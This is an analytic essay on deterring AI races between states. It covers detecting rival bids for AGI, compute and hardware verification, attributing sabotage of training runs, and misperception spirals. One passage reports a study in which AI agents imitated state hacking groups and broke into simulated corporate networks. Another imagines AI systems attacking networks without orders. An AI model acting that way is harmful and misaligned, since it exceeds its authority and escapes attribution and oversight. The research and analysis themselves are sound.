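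The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of reviews. Two independent signs appear together in 1% of cases where there is no bid. If a government reviews one harmless rival every three months for ten years, and the reviews are independent, it has a 33% chance of seeing both signs together at least once. If it reviews a dozen harmless companies once each, again independently, it has an 11% chance of seeing both signs at one or more of them.

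### Overlapping signs and deception

The 62% figure assumes that the two signs are independent, and in practice they often would not be. A surge in chip orders and a new power station might both result from one large data centre built for ordinary customers. Suppose that once one sign has appeared, the other appears 70% of the time, instead of 10%, when the rival is not making a bid, and 95% of the time when it is. Seeing both signs then raises the chance of a real bid to only 20%. A government that treated the signs as independent would put the chance at 62%, and four out of five attacks made on this evidence would hit a rival that was not making a bid.

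The danger is greater when several agencies report separately but rely on the same informant or the same satellite pictures. Their agreement looks like confirmation, although all their reports come from one source.

Deception makes this judgment harder because a state making a real bid has the strongest reason to hide it. If concealment cuts the chance of each sign appearing in a real bid from 90% to 30%, even two independent signs raise the estimate to only about 15%, the same as one sign did without concealment. Both signs would be absent in 49% of real bids, compared with 1% without concealment, so a lack of evidence would give very little reassurance.

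Exaggeration does similar damage. Companies often tell investors that they are close to a breakthrough, and if that raises the rate of false signs from 10% to 30%, the chance that a single sign reflects a real bid is only 6%. Governments may learn to ignore such claims, including one that is true.

### Would faster development bring clarity?

Nuclear rivals could count each other's missiles, but progress in AI is harder to judge because it lies in private code and data. Sarah Kreps, in a collection written with colleagues, favours a faster, more open race because the longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances states have to misjudge each other.

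The false-alarm calculation gives this some support, since cutting the period of quarterly reviews from ten years to five reduces the chance of a false double alarm from 33% to 18%. Kreps also hopes that AGI, once it arrives, would help governments avoid misunderstandings. Rivals could use it to simulate how the other side would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and if their forecasts roughly agreed, they would be less likely to blunder into war.

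How well a state can judge a rival's AI depends largely on how open the rival is. Kreps assumes that governments could follow test results and the scale of training runs, but scale has proved a poor guide to how advanced a model is, and companies do not test all their best models in public. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secretive could be at a disadvantage, and suggests that states open up in small steps that each side can verify.

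Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is dangerous, because companies in a hurry neglect safety and security. In 2023 they sometimes held new models back for many months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks with them.

Development has since been faster than Kreps expected in 2025, when AGI seemed 15 to 30 years away, but much of it is still secret. A fast, secret race may be worse than either a slow race or an open one. It creates fewer occasions for a false alarm, but governments have less time to check each alarm, and a real threat is more likely to be over before anyone confirms it.

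### Why inspection is difficult

Inspections could replace some of this guesswork, as they did with nuclear weapons, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the collection, doubt that they would work for AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspecting an AI model properly could mean examining its algorithms, its training data and how the country uses it, which could expose military weaknesses and industrial secrets.

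Vaynman and Volpe instead propose making military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies could require military systems to carry digital marks, use special hardware or run on separate networks. Long-range missiles and space rockets offer a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union launched both in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos and the rockets still stood on open pads, so observers could tell them apart. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of important markets.

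This could help with armed drones and similar weapons, but not with judging whether a civilian laboratory is close to superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the first state to build AGI will not gain a massive advantage, that a cheater could keep its lead secret only briefly, and that breakthroughs will be fairly visible because companies will want to sell them. MAIM's supporters worry about the case where these assumptions fail. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep some of their best models to themselves for a time, as Anthropic did.

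More limited inspection might still be possible. In September Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should check how much research AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) develops the last of these. Each company would log every job its chips perform, auditors would check the logs, and the public would learn what share of computing power went to making models more capable. In the paper's example, an agreement to slow down cuts this share from 66% to 20%.

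Dean and Larsen concede that determined cheating would defeat the basic version of their scheme, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means auditors could miss 6% of a company's computing power, then at Anthropic's recent spending of $10 billion a quarter, they could miss $600 million worth each quarter. At the rates used earlier, that would pay for about four training runs of 10²⁶ operations. The scheme could probably verify that a company had slowed down overall, but not that it had no dangerous project.

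### AI inspectors and hardware guarantees

Using an AI system as the inspector might remove some of the conflict between checking and secrecy. In principle, it could examine a rival's code and records, report only whether it had found a violation, and delete everything else. Arnold objects that such tools do not exist and might not exist until AI has already passed the critical thresholds. Each side would also need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

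Another approach builds the checks into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a small security processor alongside each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed agreed rules, or prevent the chip from breaking them.

Rivals would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two encryption standards, and expect governments to fear a similar hidden weakness in the processor. The two sides could design it together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each device could contain one processor from each side and shut down if their outputs differed, so neither side would have to trust the other's work.

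Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. With 29,000 compromised devices, enough for the training run described earlier, they would almost certainly select at least one.

Aarne and Petrie's system is weakest on chips that lack the processor, including older chips and any that a state makes secretly. They propose registering factories, important chips and data centres, and they expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for hidden sites. The system would therefore reduce the need for spying but not eliminate it.

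### How fast detection must be

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when such an agreement would last. Two states each get 1 while both comply. If one secretly breaks the agreement, the other eventually notices and a race begins. Winning the race safely is worth *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *d* is the probability of catastrophe and *v* is the cheater's chance of winning, cheating does not pay as long as

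*W*(1 − *d*)*v* < 1.

How quickly the other state detects the cheating determines *v*. If it notices at once, the two states are still level and *v* is about one half. The longer the cheating goes unnoticed, the larger the cheater's lead.

| Value of winning (*W*) | Risk of catastrophe (*d*) | Stable if the cheater's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
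| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the values in the top row reasonable, because states may care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. Suppose a cheater starts with an even chance of winning and gains four percentage points for each month it cheats undetected. The other state then has six months to notice if the limit is 74%, but only about six weeks if it is 56%. In the bottom row even instant detection is too slow, because the cheater's chance of winning is already too high without any lead.

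Some of the model's simplifications make agreements look more stable than they are. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, although most governments would prefer defeat to extinction. If losing the race is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the top row falls from 74% to 68%, because a cheater has less to fear from losing.

The condition also assumes that each state trusts the other to comply. Suppose the top row's values apply and two states that cheat at the same time have equal chances of winning. If detection is slow enough to give a lone cheater a 70% chance of winning, a state does better by complying only if it puts the probability of its rival cheating below about 17%. If faster detection cuts the lone cheater's chance to 60%, a state does better by complying even if it puts that probability as high as 58%. Fast detection therefore makes cheating less attractive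 and also helps an agreement hold when the states are more suspicious of each other.

Preventing violations is not always more stable than detecting them. If the chips themselves block forbidden work, a state that finds a way around the block could get far ahead while its rival's chips remained blocked. If the chips only report what they do, both states can respond quickly, but this also means a race could start almost immediately if the agreement broke down.

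### What transparency gives away

Most ways of reassuring a rival also give it something useful. Anthropic protected its secrets by removing sensitive evidence from METR's assessment, but a foreign government would then have to trust both METR and the company. Anthropic accepted a commercial disadvantage when it disclosed its training compute, according to McCandlish, who thought the information had become too important to keep secret.

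Openness can also help an attacker choose targets. A register of data centres shows where to strike, and an inspector who learns how a site protects its power supply or networks learns how to disable the site. In the earlier example of a state that could only sabotage its rival, better information might raise the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The state would then accept a loss from retaliation of up to 8.4 instead of 5.6, so it would attack in some cases where it would have held back.

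Supporters of MAIM may see this as an advantage, since they want projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. But a state that expects its rival to use inspections to plan an attack has good reason to refuse them, and the rival may then see the refusal as a sign of hostile intent.

Large data centres are visible from space, so confirming that they exist gives away little. Revealing which building houses a company's most advanced project, or where the company keeps its backup copies, would be much more dangerous. Under an agreement, developers could report their total computing power and prove that they had used their chips within the rules, without revealing which projects run at which sites. Inspectors would still have to visit some sites to check the totals, so rivals would need to agree on what the inspectors could report to their own governments.

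## Attribution: identifying who attacked

When an important training run fails, the government behind it has to determine three things before it can respond: whether someone attacked the project or something broke, who any attacker was, and whether it can prove this to its allies, its public and the state it accuses. After sabotage, all three questions may stay open for months. A missile strike, by contrast, is plainly an attack, and radar and satellites can usually show where the missile came from.

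### An attack or a fault?

Training runs fail for many ordinary reasons, such as broken hardware and software bugs. Suppose 20% of a developer's runs would fail anyway, and rivals sabotage 5% of all runs and always succeed. Out of 1,000 runs, saboteurs ruin 50, and 190 of the other 950 fail for ordinary reasons. Sabotage explains 50 of the 240 failures, or about 21%. If there are two equally likely suspects, each has only about a 10% chance of having caused a given failure.

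The developer can improve these odds without learning anything about its rivals. If its engineers can explain three-quarters of the ordinary failures, only about 48 of those remain unexplained, and sabotage accounts for about half of all unexplained cases. This assumes that the engineers never mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, but a skilled saboteur would try to disguise it as one. A saboteur could also let the run finish but make the model slightly worse than expected, which would arouse even less suspicion.

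Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, distinguish three kinds of attribution mistake. In a false alarm, the supposed victim perceives an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to break into its voter database, but the Democratic Party in Michigan had hired the hackers as a test. In a detection failure, the victim misses a real attack, as when Iran blamed the damage from Stuxnet on faulty parts and bad engineering. In a misidentification, the victim blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States attributed intrusions into its military computers to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from, but the attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

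### From technical traces to a political decision

Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution gradually reduces uncertainty, rather than simply succeeding or failing. The work takes place at three levels. Technical investigators ask how the attack worked. Operational analysts ask what kind of operation it was and what kind of organization could have run it. At the strategic level, officials ask who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond. The work does not have to happen in that order, since a spy may report a planned attack before anyone finds a trace of it on a computer.

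Attackers leave technical clues because they have habits. They reuse code and equipment, make characteristic language mistakes and work regular hours. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers in 2014, part of their evidence was that the hacking activity followed office hours in Shanghai, including a lunch break.

Such clues rarely reveal a motive or who gave the order, so uncertainty usually grows as the questions become more political. Other intelligence can help. In the Moonlight Maze case, which came to light in 1998, intruders stole data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. American investigators combined the computer evidence with intercepted communications, reports from human sources and aerial images of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. This let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government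 with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that states with strong intelligence agencies are better at attribution than even very capable companies. So an AI developer would probably need its government's help to identify a saboteur.

They also warn that analysts tend to find the culprit they expect. American officials investigating a ruined training run would probably suspect China first, and Chinese officials would suspect the United States.

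Even good evidence can leave the attacker's identity uncertain, as the example of the failed runs shows. Call the developer's country A and the two suspects B and C. Investigators find a trace that B's saboteurs leave in 60% of their attacks. The trace also appears in 20% of C's attacks, because C uses some of the same tools, and in 2% of ordinary failures. Among the 240 failures, it appears in 15 that B caused, 5 that C caused and about 4 ordinary ones. A can therefore be 84% sure that someone attacked it but only 63% sure that it was B.

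Proving to others who carried out an attack is harder than identifying the attacker. In 2014 the United States blamed North Korea for a cyberattack on Sony Pictures. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) notes that outside experts doubted the claim until the FBI released more evidence. It adds that governments may also have to show that hackers were working for a state, because tracing an attack to a country does not prove that its government ordered it. The victim of an attack on an AI project would have a further reason to keep its evidence secret. Proof of sabotage might reveal how it trained its model and monitored its networks, which would help rival developers and future attackers.

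### How one suspect gives cover to another

Poor attribution reduces the expected penalty for an attack. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 20 on an attacker and the victim has a 30% chance of identifying the attacker, the expected loss is 6. Baliga and colleagues show that when there are several possible attackers, each one's behaviour also changes the risk of retaliation for the others.

In their model, one defender faces several states that might attack it, and at most one of them has an opportunity to attack at any time. Each state knows the value, *x*, that it would gain from a successful attack, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender sees evidence that may be misleading. It gains *y*, which is less than 1, by retaliating against the guilty state, and loses 1 − *y* by retaliating against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates when the probability that a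 suspect is guilty, given the evidence, is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, it needs to be more than 75% sure.

An attacker is deterred only by how much an attack would raise its chance of suffering retaliation. If the defender would retaliate against it after 50% of its attacks, and by mistake 10% of the time when nobody has attacked, attacking raises that chance by 40 percentage points. It therefore attacks whenever *x*, its gain from attacking as a fraction of the harm it would suffer from retaliation, is above 0.4. False alarms weaken deterrence because a state that might be punished anyway has less to lose by attacking.

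In an AI race, suppose A needs to be 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates, and a certain kind of evidence appears in 70% of B's attacks and 20% of C's. If B and C attack equally often, this evidence makes A 78% sure that B is guilty, so A retaliates. If C then begins to attack three times as often, the same evidence makes A only 54% sure, and A does nothing. C's additional attacks have made A less likely to retaliate against B, which gives B a reason to attack more often too.

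A new rival has the same effect. If a fourth state, D, attacks as often as B and C and leaves the same traces as C, A's confidence that B is guilty falls from 78% to 64%. A therefore cannot work out how to deter B without considering what C and D might do. As more states become able to sabotage an AI project, each becomes harder to deter, even if A's investigators are as skilled as before.

This does not lead to an endless spiral of attacks, because suspicion depends on how often the states attack relative to one another. If B and C both doubled their attacks, neither would look less guilty. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium.

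Their results are a reason not to concentrate on the main rival. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn that if the United States focuses only on China and Russia and retaliates hard after every cyberattack, other adversaries will be tempted to attack and the United States may punish the wrong country. They recommend that it act aggressively when it has the right information and accept that it cannot respond to every attack.

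### When better detection backfires

Better detection can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the possible attackers, but the same numbers can apply to A, B and C.

A again needs to be 75% sure, and B and C are equally likely to have an opportunity to attack. Sabotage is worth 1 to B on 80% of its opportunities and 0.5 on the rest. It is worth 1 to C on half of its opportunities and 0.25 on the rest. A detects two-thirds of all attacks. If B made the detected attack, the evidence always points to B. If C made it, the evidence is equally likely to point to B or C.

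At first, A can deter some attacks. Evidence pointing to C can only come from C, so A retaliates against C when it sees such evidence. Evidence pointing to B comes from B 76% of the time, which is just enough for A to retaliate against B. B and C therefore attack only when sabotage is worth 1 to them, so B uses 80% of its opportunities to attack and C uses 50%.

A then improves its monitoring and starts to detect the one-third of B's attacks that it used to miss, but these look like C's work. When evidence points to C, C is now guilty only 38% of the time, so A stops retaliating against C, and C attacks at every opportunity. Because C attacks more often, A's confidence in evidence pointing to B also drops, to 62%, and A stops retaliating against B too. B and C now both attack whenever they can, even though A detects more attacks than before.

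In the model, better detection always strengthens deterrence if A can attribute the newly detected attacks as well as it could the old ones. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence too. An AI developer that wants to discourage sabotage should therefore learn to recognize ordinary faults, and be wary of alarms that reveal an attack without indicating who was behind it.

Seeking greater certainty about a single suspect can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States is willing to retaliate when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. An apparent attack without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States is less willing to retaliate. In the paper's example, North Korea then attacks on 33% of its opportunities, up from 25%.

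These reversals happen because the defender decides what to do after each attack, and the attackers know roughly how good its evidence is. If the defender can commit to a retaliation policy in advance, every attacker attacks less. The best policy is to retaliate more than the defender would otherwise want to after some kinds of evidence, and possibly less when the evidence is very ambiguous. The defender should also direct its threats at the rivals that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive ones.

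The model is less reliable on what form retaliation should take. In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender unsure who attacked is tempted to use the mild weapon when only the severe one would have deterred its rivals. This result counts against the gradual escalation that supporters of MAIM recommend. But the model leaves out how the target might respond to retaliation, which is the main reason for nuclear powers to start with something mild against each other.

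### False flags and attacks by AI

In a false-flag attack, the attacker tries to make the victim blame someone else. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a convincing suspect because it had attacked others before.

Baliga and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, an attacker will imitate a state that is more aggressive or easier to detect, identify or copy. China's reputation has made it a useful state to imitate, since any attacker can try to exploit America's suspicion of it. This may help explain why the United States did not retaliate for Titan Rain, a series of thefts in the early 2000s that investigators traced to addresses in China. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* lists plans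 for army helicopters and a NASA Mars orbiter among the stolen data, and attributes the lack of a response to the difficulty of identifying the attacker.

MAIM encourages states to announce what would lead them to sabotage a rival. These warnings may deter the rival, but they also make it easier for a third state to frame the state that issued them. Suppose B has publicly warned A not to begin fully automated AI research, and A begins it. C could then sabotage A's project and expect A to blame B.

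AI could make it easier for attackers to imitate other countries. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced systems to copy those countries' coding styles and operating habits. They also imagine attacks by groups of AI systems with no clear operator, which would leave the victim with nobody to punish. If an AI model broke into a network without orders, investigators would have to consider in every case whether a model had acted on its own.

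In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could pass for known "advanced persistent threats" (APTs), the security industry's name for skilled hacking groups that often work for states. The team gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the published profiles of five groups, three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. Each imitation attacked two simulated networks, one corporate and one military, while another AI system, which had a 30-minute head start, defended them. Running every attack against two different defending models made 20 experiments of about six hours each.

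The attackers broke into the company network in all ten attempts, while the defenders held the military network or reached a stalemate in all ten attempts there. In the successful attacks, 55% to 80% of the agents' techniques appeared in the public profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now operate like state hacking groups, and that techniques no longer reliably show who carried out an attack.

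Their results support a weaker conclusion. All the agents began the same way whichever group they were imitating, and differences appeared only later, in the attacks that got further. Balassone and colleagues call the agents' footprints "too generic" to tell apart, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the imitations could pass for the real groups. Many hacking groups share techniques, so an overlap of 55–80% with one profile does not show that an analyst would pick that group over another. The paper reports no test of whether human analysts were fooled. The agents also lacked some of the real groups' habits, such as writing their own malicious software. All the attackers used the same AI model, and most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which built the agents.

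Even so, AI could make attribution harder by helping attackers imitate a particular group and by making all attackers look alike. In the failed-run example, suppose AI lets C leave B's usual trace as often as B does. A's confidence that someone attacked it rises from 84% to 89%, but its confidence that B did it falls from 63% to 44%.

AI has not made attribution impossible so far. Google's threat intelligence group, whose findings Balassone and colleagues summarize, has linked at least five families of malicious software that use language models to known attackers, including the Russian military group APT28. It also reported the first known case in which AI developed an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. But these attributions come from a company, and they are little help in estimating how many AI-assisted attacks nobody has traced.

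Rid and Buchanan's account suggests that investigators may continue to identify attackers because technical habits are only part of the evidence. An AI agent that copies a group's style does not conceal the officials who ordered the attack. An attacker that rents a company's model may also leave records with that company, though one that runs a downloaded model on its own computers will not. AI could also help investigators sift evidence, but Balassone and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions. A government in a hurry might trust such attributions too much.

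### When it is better to let an attack pass

A victim that knows who attacked it may still choose to say nothing. Syria did not accuse Israel after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Edwards and colleagues explain such silence with a two-player model they call the blame game.

The attacker gains *G* from an attack and may or may not be vulnerable to blame. If the victim blames a vulnerable attacker, the attacker loses *l* and the victim gains *g*, which might come from a counterattack or from exposing the attacker. Blaming an attacker that is not vulnerable does it no harm and makes the victim look weak. The victim also loses something by staying silent, especially if its public is angry.

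A well-informed victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. If the victim cannot hurt the attacker, it assigns blame only when silence would harm it more than a futile accusation. Syria could do little to Israel, so an accusation would only have drawn attention to Syria's weakness. As public pressure grew, the United States did accuse Russia of interfering in the 2016 election, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

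A victim without good information has to estimate the probability *v* that the attacker is vulnerable. If a futile accusation costs it *C* and silence costs it *n*, it should assign blame when

*v* > (*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*).

With *C* at 10, *g* at 5 and *n* at 1, the threshold is 60%. If public anger makes silence more damaging, raising *n* to 4, the threshold falls to 40%. Public anger can therefore lead a government to make an accusation on evidence it would otherwise have considered too weak.

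When there are several suspects, the victim must be right about both who attacked and whether it can hurt the attacker. Suppose A is 63% sure that B ruined its training run, thinks there is an 80% chance that it could hurt B, and would lose as much by accusing an innocent state as by accusing one it could not hurt. The chance that accusing B would be useful is then about 50%. This is below the 60% threshold, so A should tolerate the attack.

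The attacker makes a similar calculation. If it is not vulnerable, it always attacks. If it is vulnerable and expects blame, it attacks only when its gain from the attack, *G*, is greater than its loss from being blamed, *l*. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely gains by improving attribution alone, and can deter a vulnerable attacker only by reducing *G* or increasing *l*. A state that thinks a rival's AI project will soon let the rival dominate it has a very large *G*, so it may attack even if it is sure to be caught.

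Tolerating attacks is less dangerous when they are small and frequent. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) studies hostile acts short of war and suggests treating deterrence as a long process in which one successful attack does not mean failure. Repeated attacks also give investigators more evidence to compare. Neither point helps much if a state loses its most important training run to a single attack.

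A government can also avoid some of the difficulty by deciding in advance whom to hold responsible. In 2008 Israel announced that it would blame Hamas, which governed Gaza, for rockets that another group fired from there. This gave Hamas a reason to restrain that group. A could announce that it will hold B's government responsible for any attack on A's AI projects from B's territory, including those by companies. B would then have a reason to control its hackers and its AI systems, but C would have more reason to make its attacks appear to come from B.

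Unequal skill at attribution is also dangerous. A state that cannot tell who attacked it is an easy target, and Edwards and colleagues point out that it may attack first because it has little to lose. They expect more stability if both sides get better at attribution. In an AI race, the leader's systems might also make it better at tracing attacks, and a rival that expected this might prefer to attack while it could still avoid being identified.

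### Does deterring a racer require attribution?

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that MAIM works without attribution, and this holds up fairly well for the threat against the racer. In the earlier sabotage example, a 60% chance of sabotage cuts A's expected gain from racing alone from 4 to 1.6, whoever carries it out. If two rivals would each try independently, each with a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%, and A's expected gain falls to 0.64. A small loss, such as the money wasted on a ruined project, could then deter A.

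But sabotage deters A only if A expects it. If attacks look like ordinary failures, A may blame its engineers and start again. The saboteur therefore does best to make the damage obviously deliberate while hiding its own identity. Hiding is difficult when only two countries have frontier AI, because China would be the main suspect after an obvious attack on an American project. Hiding is easier when there are several capable rivals, but A is then also more likely to retaliate against the wrong state.

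Whether A can deter sabotage also depends on attribution. In the example in which A races alone, B will attack A's project if it expects to lose no more than 8.4 from retaliation. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 20 on B, B attacks unless it thinks A has more than a 42% chance of identifying it as the attacker. Poor attribution therefore makes MAIM's threat of sabotage more credible, because B has less reason to fear retaliation.

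A lower chance of identification also makes other sabotage more attractive. In the earlier example in which both states race, B gains 5.4 by sabotaging A to improve its own chance of winning. The same retaliation would deter B from doing so if the chance of identification were above 27%. Below 27%, B would sabotage A both to get ahead in a race and to stop a one-sided bid for dominance. Between 27% and 42%, B would do so only to stop a bid for dominance. Supporters of MAIM would want the chance to fall in this middle range, but no government could set the quality of its rivals' investigations so precisely.

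Hendrycks and Khoja's claim is weakest on limiting escalation. If A retaliates when it is 63% sure that B is guilty, it will be wrong 37% of the time. In 21% of cases C carried out the attack, and in 16% nobody did. An innocent B would see A's retaliation as an unprovoked attack. B would probably have much better evidence of who was responsible than A had, and it might well respond. Edwards and colleagues likewise find that a third party or an accident can end peace between two states that would otherwise leave each other alone. C might even hope that A retaliates against B, since it would gain both from the ruin of A's project and from a fight between A and B.

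The gradual escalation that MAIM recommends assumes that each side knows what the other has done. If A thinks it is answering B's first attack and B thinks A has started a conflict, each will see its own response as restrained and the other's as an escalation.

A could reduce this danger by asking B about the attack before retaliating, perhaps through the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up. B's denial would prove little, since a guilty state would deny the attack too. But an innocent B would have a strong reason to help A find the real attacker, and B's intelligence agencies might have evidence about C that A's agencies lacked.

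## How actions are misread as hostile

Even when a government knows exactly what its rival has done, it may misjudge why. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, contrasts two explanations of how conflicts grow. In the deterrence model, an aggressor looks for weakness, and war comes when it finds some. The standard example is the Munich agreement of 1938. Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he soon took much of the rest. In the spiral model, neither side wants war, but each arms itself out of fear and treats the other's arms as proof of aggression. The standard example is Europe before 1914.

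The two models imply opposite policies. Threats restrain an aggressor but alarm a rival that only wants to be safe, while concessions calm a frightened rival but encourage an aggressor. MAIM follows the deterrence model, and Patell and Guest's ideas about how to promise restraint are closer to the spiral model. Jervis thought each model fitted only some conflicts. To choose between them, a government has to know what its rival wants, which is often what it knows least about.

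An example with invented numbers shows how a spiral can start. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is aggressive. A loses 6 points if it is firm and B is only frightened, because it starts a needless arms race, and 10 points if it is conciliatory and B is aggressive. Firmness is better only if A thinks the chance of aggression is above 37.5%, so A starts out conciliatory.

B then expands its AI programme. Either an aggressive or a frightened B would do this 80% of the time, so the expansion gives A no reason to change its estimate of the chance that B is aggressive. But Jervis observed that leaders who know they are peaceful tend to assume others know it too. If A assumes this, it will think a B with no aggressive plans has little to fear and would expand only 20% of the time. A's estimate then jumps to 63%, and A turns firm. If this frightens B into expanding again, A's estimate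 reaches 87%. A is now fairly sure that B is aggressive, although it has learned nothing about B's aims.

Jervis also found that governments see their rivals as more united and better coordinated than they are. Officials know about the quarrels and blunders behind their own side's policies, but see only the results of their rival's. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet Union could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber.

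AI companies often do things that rivals could mistake for part of a coordinated plan with their government. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A Chinese official could take this as a sign that Meta and the White House are carrying out one plan, although Meta has its own commercial reasons to want help against Chinese competitors.

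### Spying or preparing to sabotage?

Ben Buchanan applied the security dilemma to computer networks in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). A serious cyberattack can take months to prepare, so a state that wants the option in a crisis has to break into its rival's networks in peacetime. A state that only wants to defend itself may also break in to learn what its rival's hackers are planning. Buchanan cites American operations against Chinese hackers' computers that helped the United States protect its own networks. In both cases the victim finds a foreign intruder in its systems. Even if the victim correctly concludes that the intruder is only watching, the intrusion remains a threat because the intruder could use the same access for sabotage later.

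The systems an intruder has entered can help show whether the aim is spying or sabotage. In 2024 American agencies concluded that Chinese hackers in American power, water and transport networks were preparing to disrupt those networks, partly because they contained little worth stealing. An AI developer can't draw the same inference, because its models and training methods are among the most valuable things a spy could take, and they sit in the same systems that a saboteur would want to reach.

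Suppose 5% of foreign intrusions into AI developers are preparations for sabotage and the rest are spying. Saboteurs get into the training systems 90% of the time and spies 30% of the time. If the developer finds an intruder there, there is about a 14% chance that the intruder is a saboteur. A government that considers it ten times worse to ignore a saboteur than to overreact to a spy will respond whenever that chance is above 9%, so it will treat this intruder as a saboteur and usually be wrong.

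Spies could make themselves easier to distinguish from saboteurs by staying out of training systems. If only 2% of spies entered those systems, an intruder found there would be a saboteur about 70% of the time, and an intruder found anywhere else would almost certainly be a spy. But the spies would give up much of the information they wanted, and their restraint would help only if the victim knew about it.

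MAIM makes this problem worse. It requires states to watch one another's AI projects closely and be ready to disable them, and both tasks take much of the same access. A government that believed its rival had adopted MAIM would have good reason to see every spy as a possible saboteur. If it didn't find the intruder, it might make the opposite mistake. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation unaware that its rival had secretly compromised its systems through cyberattacks, so both sides would expect to win.

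### Ordinary acts with a hostile reading

Several other things that states and companies do in the AI competition can look either defensive or aggressive.

| Act | Reassuring reading | Hostile reading |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on an AI laboratory | Checking whether it is close to a red line | Learning how to sabotage it |
| Hardening a data centre | Keeping out thieves and attackers | Getting ready to race without fear of sabotage |
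| Stockpiling chips | Insurance against losing the supply | Preparing a secret training run |
| Boasting about superintelligence | Attracting investors and staff | Announcing a bid for dominance |
| Export controls | Keeping chips from a rival's armed forces | Holding back the rival's whole economy |
| Distillation | A standard way to build cheaper models | Organized theft |

Stockpiling and export controls can reinforce each other. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared that Washington would tighten its controls. An American official who saw only the orders might conclude that China was preparing for a race and recommend tighter controls, which would give Chinese companies another reason to stockpile. This is an example of the spiral model, since each side can explain its actions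 as responses to the other's.

The hostile reading is sometimes correct. Shortly before the United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Chinese leaders who think that the controls are meant to hold China back are therefore at least partly right. But they cannot tell from the controls why the United States wants the lead, because it would restrict chips whether it wanted to feel safe or to dictate terms.

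A company's boasts are hard to interpret because the same words could be a sales pitch or describe a national project. The US and Chinese governments recently made this harder. CBS News reported that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If officials use the term for AI in general, they lose the clearest word for what MAIM is supposed to prevent. A Chinese analyst who reads that Washington is investing in super intelligence would then have to work out whether it is funding better office software or seeking dominance.

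The dispute over distillation is different because the two sides disagree less about what happened than about whether it is acceptable. American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in September, and American officials regard it as theft. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Both descriptions are partly true, because developers everywhere use distillation, but the biggest American ones restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing products.

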